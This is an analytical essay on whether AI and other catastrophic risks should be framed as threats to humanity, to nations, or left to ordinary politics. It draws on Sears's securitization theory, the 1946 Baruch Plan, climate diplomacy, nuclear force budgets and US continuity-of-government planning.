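After Hiroshima, the scientists had a public audience, and governments moved quickly. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The Soviet Union agreed in December, and in January 1946 the General Assembly set up the commission in its first resolution. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) describe a series of plans from these months and treat them as radical but serious proposals.

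The best-known early plan is the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, named after Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, did much of the thinking behind it. Making fuel for power stations involves many of the same steps as making bombs, so inspectors who visited national plants would have to guess at intentions. The report therefore proposed an international authority that would control the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant itself, while countries kept safer work such as medical research. Any country that ran its own enrichment plant would be breaking the rules, whatever reason it gave. A country that seized the authority's plants on its territory would still need time to make bombs, so the others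 would have a warning.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the commission. "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead," Baruch told it on 14 June 1946 (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2005). Few governments, if any, have so plainly named humanity as what must be protected. But Baruch had also changed the proposal so that violators would face punishment and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system of control was working.

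Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out controls afterwards, with the veto intact. The Soviet Union had reason to object to Baruch's version, which would have made it open its mines and factories to foreigners while the United States still had its bombs. Even after giving them up, the Americans would know how to make more. Countries friendly to the United States had a majority in the United Nations, so a Soviet government without a veto could expect to lose any dispute about violations. Stalin also had a bomb project, which he had greatly expanded in August 1945. The Americans saw Gromyko's plan as a demand that they disarm on trust.

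Neither side moved much. On 1 July, while the talks continued, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. In August, Congress barred the government from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain. The commission approved the American plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not go ahead without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

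Sears sees this as a case of national framings winning out over one centred on humanity. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article that builds on his work, points to disagreement about the threat itself. According to its author's summary, Truman was only half persuaded of the case for international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people accepted that the bomb endangered everyone, states had arranged their security around it.

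Zaidi and Dafoe's account is more complicated, since they also draw lessons about secrecy, muddled policymaking and participants whose support for cooperation was cautious or cynical. The dispute over who should disarm first would have been hard to settle even between governments that both feared for humanity. A Soviet leader could sincerely believe that the bomb threatened everybody and still refuse to leave the Americans with the only bombs in the meantime.

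### States that expect to last forever

*Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) traces such failures to how governments think about time. Anyone who warns that nuclear war could end humanity implies that humanity's time may be limited, but Uchaev and Kvartalnov argue that the system of sovereign states depends on the assumption that political life will continue indefinitely. Officials within that system therefore tend to "eternalize" a threat, or interpret it as something humanity can live with for good. Uchaev and Kvartalnov find this tendency in the atomic talks of the 1940s and the climate debates of 1987 to 1992. To accept the warnings fully, diplomats would have had to question the state system itself, which few have a mandate to do.

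This problem differs from a short political horizon. An official who eternalizes a threat may plan fifty years ahead and assume the state will still exist. A constant 1% chance of catastrophe each year, as in the earlier example, comes to 87% over two centuries, so nobody can consistently accept that figure and also expect the state to last forever. Officials could resolve the contradiction by working to lower the risk, but it is easier to regard it as under control.

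If Uchaev and Kvartalnov are right, giving long-lived security institutions responsibility for AI would lengthen political horizons but might not correct this other error. Even continuity-of-government plans assume that there will be a state after the disaster. But two historical cases are weak evidence for such a general claim, and a negotiator's reluctance to discuss the end of humanity could have more ordinary causes, such as instructions from home.

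### Futerman's argument about AI

Gideon Futerman applied Sears's theory to AI in 2024, in a reply to Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. He counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essays and 6 of "humanity". Of 7 uses of "existential", only one clearly referred to the danger AI poses to humanity, while three described a race with China. Futerman concluded that the essays present China as the threat and the United States, or at most the "free world", as what must be protected. Sears had found the same combination of a rival nation as the threat and one's own nation as what must be protected behind the failures he studied.

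Futerman also denied that Aschenbrenner was merely predicting a government project. If such a project needs enormous sums that only a security emergency could free up, an influential essay declaring one makes the project more likely.

Word counts are a crude measure, and these don't reflect how much of Aschenbrenner's plan concerns safety. Futerman has a better argument against the plan itself. The government would have to treat AI as a contest for national survival to gain the lead, then stop doing so to use that lead for safety. He doubts that security establishments could make that change, since they easily believe they are in a race when they are not. The Manhattan Project, for example, continued after the German bomb project had failed.

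Futerman would rather see governments treat the technology as the threat, and thinks they might then agree to halt its development. He expects AI to be easier to securitize on humanity's behalf than climate change, which is a discouraging precedent. Climate change has no simple solution and takes decades of structural change to slow, whereas governments could declare a moratorium on AI at once. A moratorium would also affect far fewer people than climate measures would. And leading AI companies have publicly acknowledged that their products might endanger humanity's existence, so they would find it harder to deny the danger than oil companies did.

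Futerman also draws some hope from the atomic case. In 1946 one side already had the bomb, but nobody yet has superintelligence, so neither side would have to surrender an advantage it holds, and neither can be sure of winning. He adds that governments drafted and negotiated the Baruch Plan within about a year, though that is limited comfort because the plan failed.

Some of these reasons look weaker than they did in 2024. Spending on AI has grown so much that a halt would hurt many more investors, suppliers and workers. Anthropic has called for democracies to lead, so people can now cite the industry in support of either framing. Negotiating before anyone has superintelligence is still an advantage, but it will not last long if Aschenbrenner's forecast of 2028 is right.

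### Framing or interests

The theory that great powers cooperate when they have to give up little is simpler than Sears's and fits his cases about as well. A small number of companies made most of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and they could develop substitutes. President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, when the United States had a large nuclear arsenal and little military need for germ weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five powers keep their nuclear weapons. In most of the failures, states would have had to give up something they valued highly, such as nuclear weapons, fossil fuels or a chance to lead in AI.

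In the invented example, framing changes how large the risk of 20 seems, while interests set the 10 and the 50. Restraint might follow because the 20 rose or because the 10 and the 50 were small to begin with, and a list of outcomes cannot show which. Ten cases is also a generous count, since four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate. E-International Relations' *A Well-Intentioned Curse?* notes that the Copenhagen School explained weak climate measures in 1998 in a way that does not need a national framing. In its account, the problem is global and moral but the damage is local, and this mismatch weakens the pressure for an effective international regime.

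Scholars also disagree about which attempts have succeeded. Haydn Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, asks whether the biological weapons treaty should count as a success, since the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme ever. Uchaev and Kvartalnov hold that no attempt to securitize nuclear weapons or climate change as threats to humanity has succeeded, while Sears counts two nuclear cases as at least partial successes.

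One problem is that Sears's definition of macrosecuritization failure includes the lack of a sufficient response from states. Such failures therefore leave humanity in danger by definition, and the definition excludes cases in which the framing failed but states acted anyway. When a reader pressed him on this, Futerman conceded that the definition is slippery and that he could imagine such cases.

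Belfield also suggests a case that Sears left out, the limits on missile defences that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972. This case fits the theory poorly, because concern for national security produced the restraint. The superpowers accepted the limits, in a treaty that lasted thirty years, largely because a race to build defences could have weakened each side's ability to deter the other.

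Sears might have answered that he never set framing against interests. His theory includes both the balance of power and the influence of domestic groups, and a government's idea of its interests depends partly on what it fears. Unlike a list of outcomes, the close study of the 1940s also shows that the American government proposed a far-reaching plan in humanity's name while attaching conditions that protected its own monopoly. This is good evidence that both framings were at work, but much weaker evidence that a purer humanity framing would have won Stalin over.

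### Who speaks for humanity

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, worry about what would happen if a humanity framing succeeded. They object to treating risks as threats, a distinction from Corry's work on riskification. A government can hope to defeat a threat and end the emergency, but risks are conditions that might someday lead to harm, and those are everywhere. Governments that used emergency powers against every risk to humanity might never find a reason to stop. Hobson and Corry's example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future invention could make civilization very easy to destroy, which they think leads to surveillance of the whole planet.

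Hobson and Corry ask who gets to define humanity. People have committed much violence in the name of civilization, and have often classed others as savages outside it. Talk of a single humanity can also hide that some countries do more to create a danger while others are more exposed to it. Sears assumed that the logic of security stays the same when the thing it protects changes. Hobson and Corry doubt this, because that logic developed around sovereign states and may bring the habits of national security with it. They fear that a global security elite would pursue "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity".

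The Baruch Plan illustrates the worry, although Hobson and Corry do not use it. Soviet officials saw the proposed authority as disguised American control, because they could not veto its decisions and the United States had majority support in the United Nations. An international AI authority could meet the same suspicion. It would need to monitor data centres and limit who trained the largest systems, and the states with the most chips and expertise would probably supply many of its staff and rules. Countries without advanced AI might see it as a way for those states to protect their lead.

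Sears had begun to accept part of this criticism. In a 2020 exchange that Belfield quotes, he asked who defines humanity "and for what ends", and admitted that his own work obscured differences between communities. He thought calling existential risk a global priority required a truly global discussion.

*Progressive and regressive securitisation* judges a securitization largely by how exclusive its referent object is, a standard that might help here. A national framing of AI does badly by that standard from the start. A humanity framing does well in principle, but whether it did well in practice would depend on its voting rules, inspections and sharing of benefits.

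### Whether states would accept it

Some readers of Futerman's essay agreed that Aschenbrenner had neglected the humanity framing, but still preferred his course or doubted that the alternative was feasible. One reader had come to favor approaching national security officials because political opposition to other measures seemed too strong, and thought those officials might have influence with Republicans. This reader asked what other options there were if neither a humanity framing nor a pause was likely.

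Futerman replied that pessimism about framing AI as a threat to humanity is no reason to adopt a national framing, because the national framing has such a poor record. He considers the national framing common but avoidable. Experts had some success in raising the alarm about ozone and nuclear winter, and people who worry about AI have more money and time to do the same than the atomic scientists had. AI might also stay out of security politics, which he thinks is probably safer than a national framing. Governments can restrict the spread of model weights and improve cybersecurity through ordinary politics.

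Sears's argument is better as a case against framing the threat as national than as evidence that framing it as a threat to humanity would succeed. Sears counts ten attempts at the humanity framing, of which six failed, and no great power gave up its main means of defence in any of the four successes.

*Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) supports Sears's approach to nuclear weapons but concludes that it will succeed only if states see it as serving their own national security. No nation would be secure in a catastrophe that destroyed civilization, so protecting humanity and protecting the nation ought to coincide. Lewis-Jones finds it paradoxical that nuclear states do not act accordingly, and attributes this partly to their attachment to seeing themselves as nuclear powers. AI may be easier, because no state has yet built an identity around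 having superintelligence.

Lewis-Jones's condition also suggests a framing between Sears's two. An American or Chinese official could believe that the nation needs protection and that the main threat to it is an AI system its own laboratories cannot control. Futerman allows for something like this, since he expects national securitization to speed up AI development unless people see the AI itself as the threat. This framing would suit officials whose job is to protect a country, and it would give them less reason to hurry, because being first to build an uncontrollable system would protect nobody. But they would have to believe that loss of control was a serious possibility, since officials who trusted their own engineers to prevent it would fear only the rival country.

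## The case for keeping AI risk in ordinary politics

Someone can believe that AI might cause a catastrophe without wanting a government to declare an emergency, whether on behalf of the nation or of humanity. Governments keep aircraft, medicines and nuclear power stations safe mostly through laws, inspections and courts, and some critics of both security framings want them to treat AI the same way. These critics worry that a security framing would give decisions to people whom nobody can easily question, without making a catastrophe less likely.

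### Governing a frontier model without an emergency

Wæver sums up his preference as "less security, more politics!" He is mainly concerned that officials who can call an issue a security problem can use the label to take control of decisions about it and change the rules on anyone who objects. Moving an issue back into ordinary politics can take a lot of work. In the Cold War, West German leaders first reassured the Eastern regimes that nobody was about to overthrow them, which removed one excuse for repression.

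Corry focuses more on a policy's aims. Morsut and Engen (2023), in *Interfacing risk logic, riskification, and risk governance*, quote him describing riskification as leading to "programmes for permanent changes aimed at reducing vulnerability". Such programmes take precautions before anyone knows where the harm will come from.

Suppose a company trains a model that is very good at finding flaws in hospital software. Under a security framing, officials might order the company not to release it, based on secret evidence. Under Wæver's approach, a regulator would have to give public reasons, the company could appeal, and legislators could change the rules if they disliked the result. The US and Chinese governments might also reassure each other about such models, so that neither treated the other's research as preparation for an attack. Riskification would start earlier, with routine tests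 of every large model, and would also include money for hospitals to repair their software.

In practice, the line between riskification and emergency measures is less clear. Morsut and Engen cite the Covid-19 lockdowns as riskification because authorities explained them openly and the public largely accepted them, but lockdowns also look like emergency measures. Corry himself says the politics of risk has its own dangers. Permanent programmes could be as hard to end as the emergency powers that he and Hobson worry about.

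### Leicht's self-fulfilling prophecy

In March 2025, Anton Leicht argued in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* that security agencies were far from certain to take a leading role in AI soon, and that people who kept predicting it were helping to bring it about. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published a week earlier, and Aschenbrenner both assume that the agencies will take that role. Leicht uses "securitization" to mean any shift of decisions about building or releasing AI from civilian and commercial circles to national security ones, which is closer to the Paris School's usage than to the Copenhagen School's.

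Leicht thinks several groups gain from the prediction. Leading AI developers could build close ties with the government and security arrangements that new competitors could not match. Defence contractors could win multi-year contracts, and Wang's Scale AI had just received one. Safety advocates could gain because Republicans, who had little appetite for regulating a commercial technology, might accept safety rules for a strategic one. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* suggests that AI companies have another motive, because they can fend off unwelcome regulation at home by describing foreign AI as a threat to the West's existence.

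Other people then adjust to the prediction. A policy organization that expects security agencies to take over will rewrite its proposals to suit them, and funders will look for similar work. The prediction comes true partly because so many people prepared for it. Leicht also expects the change to be very hard to reverse, because officials would have classified the information, companies would depend on the contracts, and the Pentagon would defend its new budget.

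Leicht's argument about incentives is a good reason to give these predictions less weight, but it doesn't show that they are false. He accepts that AI may matter more to national security than he thought. Safety advocates also turned to security language because they expected to fail in ordinary politics, which counts partly against his proposal.

Leicht hoped for a coalition of free-market technologists, opponents of foreign conflict and people concerned about safety. These groups could probably agree to keep the Pentagon out of AI, but they are much less likely to agree on a civilian regulator, because many free-market technologists oppose any regulator.

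### Events since early 2025

Leicht supported his doubts with observations about the United States and China. The United States spent only a tiny share of its defence budget on AI. When President Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian benefits and risks. The technology wing of his coalition wanted the government to stay out of the industry. The Chinese government seemed to treat AI laboratories more like car manufacturers than arms makers.

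Much of the American part is now out of date. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Leicht's later essay *Locked Down* describes the security apparatus questioning AI releases. Filters that made Anthropic's Fable model refuse dangerous requests eventually satisfied the administration. Leicht points out that this cannot work for open-source models, because anyone who downloads one can train the safeguards out.

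Political support has also grown. In May 2026, Ball and a co-author from the other party wrote in *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren't Doing Nearly Enough* that AI posed "immediate risks to national security" (Ball, 2026). Both had guided AI policy, under different presidents.

Some of what Leicht described has lasted. Private companies still build the frontier models. The Commerce Department is a civilian agency and used trade law, so even the withdrawal was only partly a takeover by the security agencies. His view of China is harder to check. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* finds that China treats threats from AI as challenges to social stability and national development, which could fit either a civilian or a military programme.

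These events do not settle whether the predictions caused anything. More capable models might have alarmed the government anyway, and nobody can test what it would have done without the predictions. The order of events gives Leicht some support, however, because the language changed first. The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps* describes "AI security" replacing "AI safety" in American policy after speeches by Vice President JD Vance in early 2025, more than a year before the export controls.

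### Safety thresholds in an arms race

Security arguments may also lower the standards a dangerous technology has to meet. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry, argue this in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). They start with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and then on commercial nuclear power. During the Cold War, Starr tried to work out how safe a technology had to be, and proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. Engineers would estimate the risk, but in a democracy they would not decide how much the public should bear.

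If the catastrophe in the earlier example, with its 1% annual chance, would kill everyone, each person faces a risk equivalent to 10,000 deaths a year per million people. That is a hundred times Starr's limit, so the annual chance would have to fall to 0.01% to meet it. An ordinary safety standard could therefore rule out such a technology without any claim about national survival.

Measuring the risk is much harder because nobody can run repeated tests for human extinction. Engineers can repeatedly test a reactor's emergency shutdown system, and the strictest level in the scale that Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands.

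Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism", which means keeping the terms of safety engineering but changing their meaning. A safety case, for example, is normally an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, and what counts as acceptable must be decided beforehand. AI developers have applied the term to much vaguer claims, such as that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a threshold. The American military has also relaxed its approach. The Defense Department set up Task Force Lima to work out how to evaluate general-purpose AI models for defence, but it looked at broad capabilities and ended with a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the wider belief that removing safety oversight brings security.

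The evidence that AI developers use looser methods is fairly strong, but the evidence that talk of an arms race is the cause is weaker. Developers might have used the same methods because nobody knew how to set a precise threshold for a general-purpose model. Khlaaf and Myers West also doubted that AI was as capable as its promoters claimed. That doubt has held up poorly, but more capable systems need safety thresholds at least as much as less capable ones do.

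They regard existential risk from AI as speculative, so they are awkward allies for anyone whose main concern is AI catastrophe. They don't object to security institutions as such, and they want military AI to meet the defence establishment's existing safety standards, which they consider much better than those AI companies have offered in their place.

### Institutional reform and resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan propose a broader civilian programme in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of the transformation will depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on those capabilities. Kapoor and Narayanan had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published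 in April 2025.

Kapoor and colleagues criticize AI executives who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. They think some of the industry's strongest critics share this assumption and therefore mainly want to slow AI down to make it safe. They are nearly as critical of people who want to protect existing institutions from any change. For instance, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, and the researchers would ask how regulators could make testing faster.

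They want many defences against AI's risks and call resilience the most neglected. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so policy must do more than keep models out of the wrong hands. This is a problem for security strategies that rely heavily on guarding model weights.

Resilience also suits politicians with short horizons better than most kinds of prevention. A hospital that secures its software against AI-assisted attacks is also safer from ordinary criminals this year, so a minister can point to a benefit before the next election. Resilience would help much less after a loss of control that left nobody able to respond. Even if society adopted AI slowly, that might not help if the dangerous system were still inside the laboratory that built it.

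Much therefore depends on how soon AI can do AI research by itself. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously and have begun testing it. Expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced, which suggests the agents could not yet do open-ended research. The researchers plan to repeat the tests with better models, and if they succeed, institutions may have much less time to reform.

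### What security language did for climate change

Climate change shows what can happen when people use security language about a global danger for many years. The United Nations Security Council debated it in 2007 and 2011, and many governments included it in their national security strategies, according to E-International Relations' *Climate Change, Environmental Security Studies and the Morality of Climate Security*. By August 2022, 18 national governments had declared a climate emergency.

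Scholars disagree about how much treating climate change as a security threat has achieved. A student essay published by E-International Relations cites research that credits securitization with helping to produce agreements from the 1992 climate convention to the 2015 Paris Agreement. The claim is doubtful for the convention and the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which came before security language became common at the United Nations in the early 2000s, but more believable for Paris. The essay also cites studies of fisheries and of China's water policy in which securitization made governments more competitive or less willing to cooperate. *What's at Stake in Securitising Climate Change?* (2013) raises the concern that linking climate to security could justify larger military budgets without addressing the causes of warming.

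*Strategic desecuritization under asymmetry* (He and Feng, 2026) traces the climate diplomacy of Pacific island states from the Boe Declaration of 2018. Describing climate change as a security threat brought the islands attention and resources, but it also drew in stronger outside powers, which began to reshape the agenda around their own security concerns. The islands later narrowed their security language while still treating climate change as urgent, and tried to regain control through institutions such as the Pacific Resilience Facility. AI safety advocates who recruit security agencies could end up in a similar position, because the agencies are far more powerful than the advocates.

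Some of the disagreement comes from treating all security language alike. *The Securitisation of Climate Change* compares Germany, Mexico, Turkey and the United States, and distinguishes between appeals to protect territory, individuals or the planet, as well as between the language of threat and that of risk. A warning about refugees crossing a border may lead to quite different policies from a warning about the planet's future.

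In 1995 Wæver collected several objections to treating the environment as a security issue, but only some of them apply well to AI. One was that environmental damage is mostly unintentional, whereas security politics deals with hostile intentions. This objection applies to an accidental loss of control of AI, but not to a terrorist's misuse of a model. Another was that central governments are badly placed to deal with dispersed environmental problems. Central control is more practical for frontier AI, because it comes from a small number of companies with very large data centres.

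Wæver's warning about "us" and "them" applies to AI more directly. People who think of threats as foreign may overlook what their own country contributes to them, and American companies build many of the systems that worry American officials.

Even for organized violence, where security language fits most naturally, there is little evidence that it helps. Kivimäki (2025), in *Is Securitisation a Natural and Useful Response to Existential Threats?*, compared the language in American presidential papers with the country's success in reducing organized violence. The correlations did not support the view that security framing helps. But presidents may well use more security language about the worst conflicts, which would make it look ineffective even if it helped.

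### Whether ordinary politics can look far enough ahead

The main reply to all these critics is that ordinary politics produced the short horizon. Legislators who neglect flood defences because voters do not reward that work are unlikely to prepare better for a catastrophe that has never happened. Defenders of ordinary politics can answer that it also creates rules and institutions that outlast the people who set them up.

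A statute can outlast political attention because it stays in force if later governments do nothing. California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, took effect on 1 January 2026. In *AI raises the stakes for national security*, Lehane (2026) calls it and a similar New York law landmark legislation, though as an OpenAI executive he has an interest in how governments regulate the industry. A later government could still weaken such a law by refusing to fund its enforcement.

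Standards can set in advance how much risk is acceptable and what evidence a developer must provide. The European Union's AI Act sorts many uses of AI into levels of risk and puts stricter duties on the riskier ones. In *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ebers supports this approach but finds that important parts of the Act do not follow it. He thinks the Act contains the tools to correct them.

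**Liability** makes a developer pay for the harm it causes, so the developer has a reason to look ahead even if the government does not. In the earlier example, a developer liable for the full loss of 100 units at any point in fifty years would face an expected cost of 39.5 units and would buy the 10-unit programme. But a company cannot pay more than it owns. If its assets were worth 20 units, its expected cost would be only 7.9, and it would save money by not buying the programme. Compulsory insurance would help with large accidents, but no insurer could pay out after human extinction.

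Standing evaluation bodies could test new models and publish the results every few months, giving journalists something to report before a disaster. That might help with a problem Gilens and colleagues identified, which is that voters hear so little about prevention. These bodies still depend on politicians for their budgets and instructions. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, little more than a year after creating it.

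All of these measures take time. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it did not enter into force until August 2024. Somebody also has to persuade politicians to act, which the climate literature suggests may be difficult without some talk of disaster. *Politics for the day after tomorrow* argues that apocalyptic warnings help legitimize the routine management of climate risk. If AI is similar, people who want to keep it in ordinary politics may need alarming language to get their laws passed, and would then face the Pacific islands' problem of keeping control of the agenda.

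## How nuclear deterrence and continuity planning weigh rare catastrophes

Planning for nuclear war is the best evidence that security institutions can prepare for a disaster that ordinary politics would neglect. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, yet the United States has paid for nuclear forces, bunkers and emergency plans under fourteen presidents. It has spent heavily on weapons to deter an attack and has maintained, with some interruptions, its plans for preserving the government, but it has repeatedly refused to spend much on protecting the population.

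### Planning against what a rival could do

Mutual assured destruction depends on forces that could survive a nuclear attack and still hit back, which *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls a secure second strike.

American planners based the number of weapons they needed for deterrence mainly on what the Soviet Union could do, and much less on how likely it was to attack. In the 1960s Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, wanted forces that could absorb a Soviet attack and then destroy at least a fifth of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Suppose planners decide that 100 warheads must reach their targets. If they expect a surprise attack to destroy 60% of their warheads and a fifth of the remainder to fail, they need 100 / (0.4 × 0.8), or about 313. If the rival's missiles become accurate enough to destroy 80%, they need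 625. These numbers are the same whether the chance of an attack is one in a hundred a year or one in a million.

This is how deterrence planning avoids discounting a disaster for being unlikely, as happens with flood defences. Likelihood matters earlier, when a government decides whom to plan against. British submarines could destroy dozens of American cities, but American planners don't size their forces against Britain. Once a danger seems plausible enough to include, planners give it full weight, and they can give it too much. In the late 1950s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, but in 1961 it had only a handful.

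The spending is easier to measure than the reasoning behind it. The Congressional Budget Office's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025) puts the ten-year cost of American nuclear forces at $946 billion, or about $95 billion a year. The office prepares cost estimates for Congress, and the law requires it to update this one every two years. The total includes $357 billion to operate the forces, $309 billion for new or refurbished weapons and the submarines, missiles and aircraft that carry them, $79 billion to modernize command and early-warning systems, and $72 billion for laboratories and factories. The other $129 billion is an allowance for cost overruns, which such programmes usually have. The total excludes a large recent increase in the cost of Sentinel, the new land-based missile.

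The estimate is 25% higher than the one CBO made two years earlier. It is nearly double the $494 billion in CBO's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2019 to 2028*, although it covers later years and neither figure is adjusted for inflation.

Much of this money buys equipment that will outlast several governments. The Air Force expects Sentinel to serve into the 2070s, and CBO's *Approaches for Managing the Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2017 to 2046* also estimates costs over thirty years. Missile crews are on duty around the clock, some submarines are always at sea, and the weapons laboratories have permanent staffs, so the people doing this work don't have to persuade each new government that nuclear war is worth thinking about.

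Still, foresight has been uneven. For several decades the United States fielded no new nuclear weapons or delivery systems and extended the lives of old ones, so it now has to refurbish or replace essentially all of them within about twenty years. Nuclear forces' share of defence funding rose from 3.9% in 2014 to 7.4% in 2025, and CBO expects it to peak at 9.1% in 2031. Waiting may have been sensible after the Soviet Union collapsed, but it also resembles the postponement that short political horizons produce elsewhere.

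Nuclear spending also benefits politicians before the next election. Shipyards and missile bases employ voters, and senators from states with missile bases have long worked together to protect land-based missiles. A large nuclear budget therefore does not prove that anyone in Congress is weighing a catastrophe fifty years away.

### How continuity of government works

Continuity of government has fewer beneficiaries of this kind, so it is a better test. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) handles disaster relief but also coordinates continuity plans. Its *Federal Continuity Directive* (2024) sets the rules for executive agencies, from the intelligence services to the Postal Service.

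An agency starts by listing its essential functions, the work it cannot put off even in a disaster. The Treasury, for example, might list making federal payments. Some of these functions support the national essential functions, which the country needs to get through a catastrophe, and so must continue without interruption. FEMA's *Continuity Operations* lists ensuring constitutional government under all conditions as the first national function. The agency then works out which staff, equipment, records and buildings each of its own functions depends on, and looks for weak points, such as a single computer centre that handles every payment.

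Next, the agency lists who takes over if its leaders die or can't be reached. FEMA's *Continuity Operations Division* calls such a list an order of succession. The best known, for the presidency, runs from the vice president through the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate to the cabinet. One cabinet member in that line stays away when the others gather for the State of the Union address.

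If the headquarters is unusable, staff move to another site or work from home, with enough money, equipment and contracts to continue for at least 30 days. If the headquarters staff cannot work at all, the agency uses devolution, which WaterISAC's *FEMA Releases Revised Continuity Guidance* defines as transferring authority and responsibilities to designated staff at another facility. In the example, a Treasury office in another city would start approving payments without waiting for instructions from Washington.

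Agencies also have to test these arrangements, fix any problems and report on their readiness. Each agency has a continuity coordinator of at least assistant secretary rank, who meets the deputy secretary every quarter, and a manager who runs the programme day to day. FEMA (2020) describes a permanent continuity directorate with six divisions and its own emergency operations centre at Mount Weather, Virginia. The agencies' strategic plans cover only three to five years, about the length of a presidential term, but the requirement to keep making them lasts.

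Continuity planners start from the function they want to protect, then assess the threats to it. The Treasury needs another way to make payments whether its building burns down, floods or is destroyed in a nuclear attack, so fairly common emergencies help to justify preparing for a very rare one. Officials can approve the plan without agreeing on the odds of nuclear war. But a backup office that works well after a fire may be useless after an attack on fifty cities.

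### From Eisenhower to the current guidance

President Eisenhower's government built much of the physical system. In an exercise in June 1955, Eisenhower and about 15,000 federal employees left Washington for relocation sites. In the same decade, the government built the underground centre at Mount Weather and began work on a bunker for Congress under the Greenbrier, a luxury hotel in West Virginia. Technicians posing as the hotel's television repairmen kept the bunker ready for thirty years, until a newspaper revealed it in 1992. Congress never used the bunker, and a government that thought only about the next election would have had little reason to pay for it.

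Interest in continuity planning faded after the Cold War and returned on 11 September 2001, when President George W. Bush activated the continuity plans and began sending about a hundred officials at a time to live and work in bunkers outside Washington. Bush issued a new national continuity policy in 2007, and President Obama replaced it in 2016. President Biden signed another, National Security Memorandum 32, on 19 January 2025, his last full day in office. The White House's *Executive Order on the Partial Revocation of Executive Order 13961* (2025), issued the same day, transferred a role from a committee President Trump had set up in 2020 to a committee under the new memorandum.

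Two months later, Trump ordered officials to review these policies within 180 days, in the White House's *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025). The order called for simpler continuity planning but kept its aim of "an enduring readiness posture". It also required a review of emergency duties that President Reagan had assigned to federal departments in November 1988, more than 36 years earlier.

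The threats that continuity planning addresses have changed more than its methods. FEMA's *Continuity Guidance Circular* (2024) emphasizes hostile states, climate and cyberattacks. The system began as a response to Soviet bombers, and it outlasted the Soviet Union partly because officials found other reasons to keep it.

Ordinary politics can still disrupt continuity planning. In February, Phillips (2026) warned a House subcommittee that delays in full-year funding could undermine readiness for terrorism and large disasters, and noted FEMA's central role in continuity of government. In a May briefing, Nevada's emergency management office (Nevada OEM, 2026) reported 118 days of shutdowns at the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees FEMA, and a smaller FEMA response force.

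The plans are also weakest where elected politicians themselves would have to change the rules. Under the Constitution, new members of the House of Representatives must be elected. A 2005 law calls for special elections within 49 days if more than 100 seats fall vacant, so the House could be badly short of members for seven weeks after an attack. Appointing temporary replacements would require a constitutional amendment, and Congress has never passed one that allows this.

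### Civil defence for everyone else

Governments have done far less to help the population survive a nuclear war. In 1951 President Truman asked Congress for about $400 million for civil defence and received about $32 million, less than a thousandth of that year's military spending. In 1957 an expert panel under Rowan Gaither advised Eisenhower to spend about $25 billion on fallout shelters. Eisenhower refused, and his government encouraged families to build their own.

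Congress funded civil defense more generously when war seemed close. During the Berlin crisis in the summer of 1961, it quickly gave President Kennedy the $207 million he requested, mostly to find and stock shelters. Kennedy asked for nearly $700 million the following year, when the crisis had eased, and got less than a fifth of it. In 1982 Reagan proposed spending $4.2 billion over seven years, largely to prepare for evacuating cities. Congress cut the first year's request from about $250 million to about $150 million.

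Short political horizons are only one possible reason legislators were reluctant to fund shelters. Hydrogen bombs made many shelters look futile, and some strategists worried that a country with good shelters would seem ready to start a war. Legislators could reasonably have thought the money would save few lives. But that doubt doesn't explain why they funded shelters during the 1961 Berlin crisis and then lost interest, since the shelters were no less useful in 1962.

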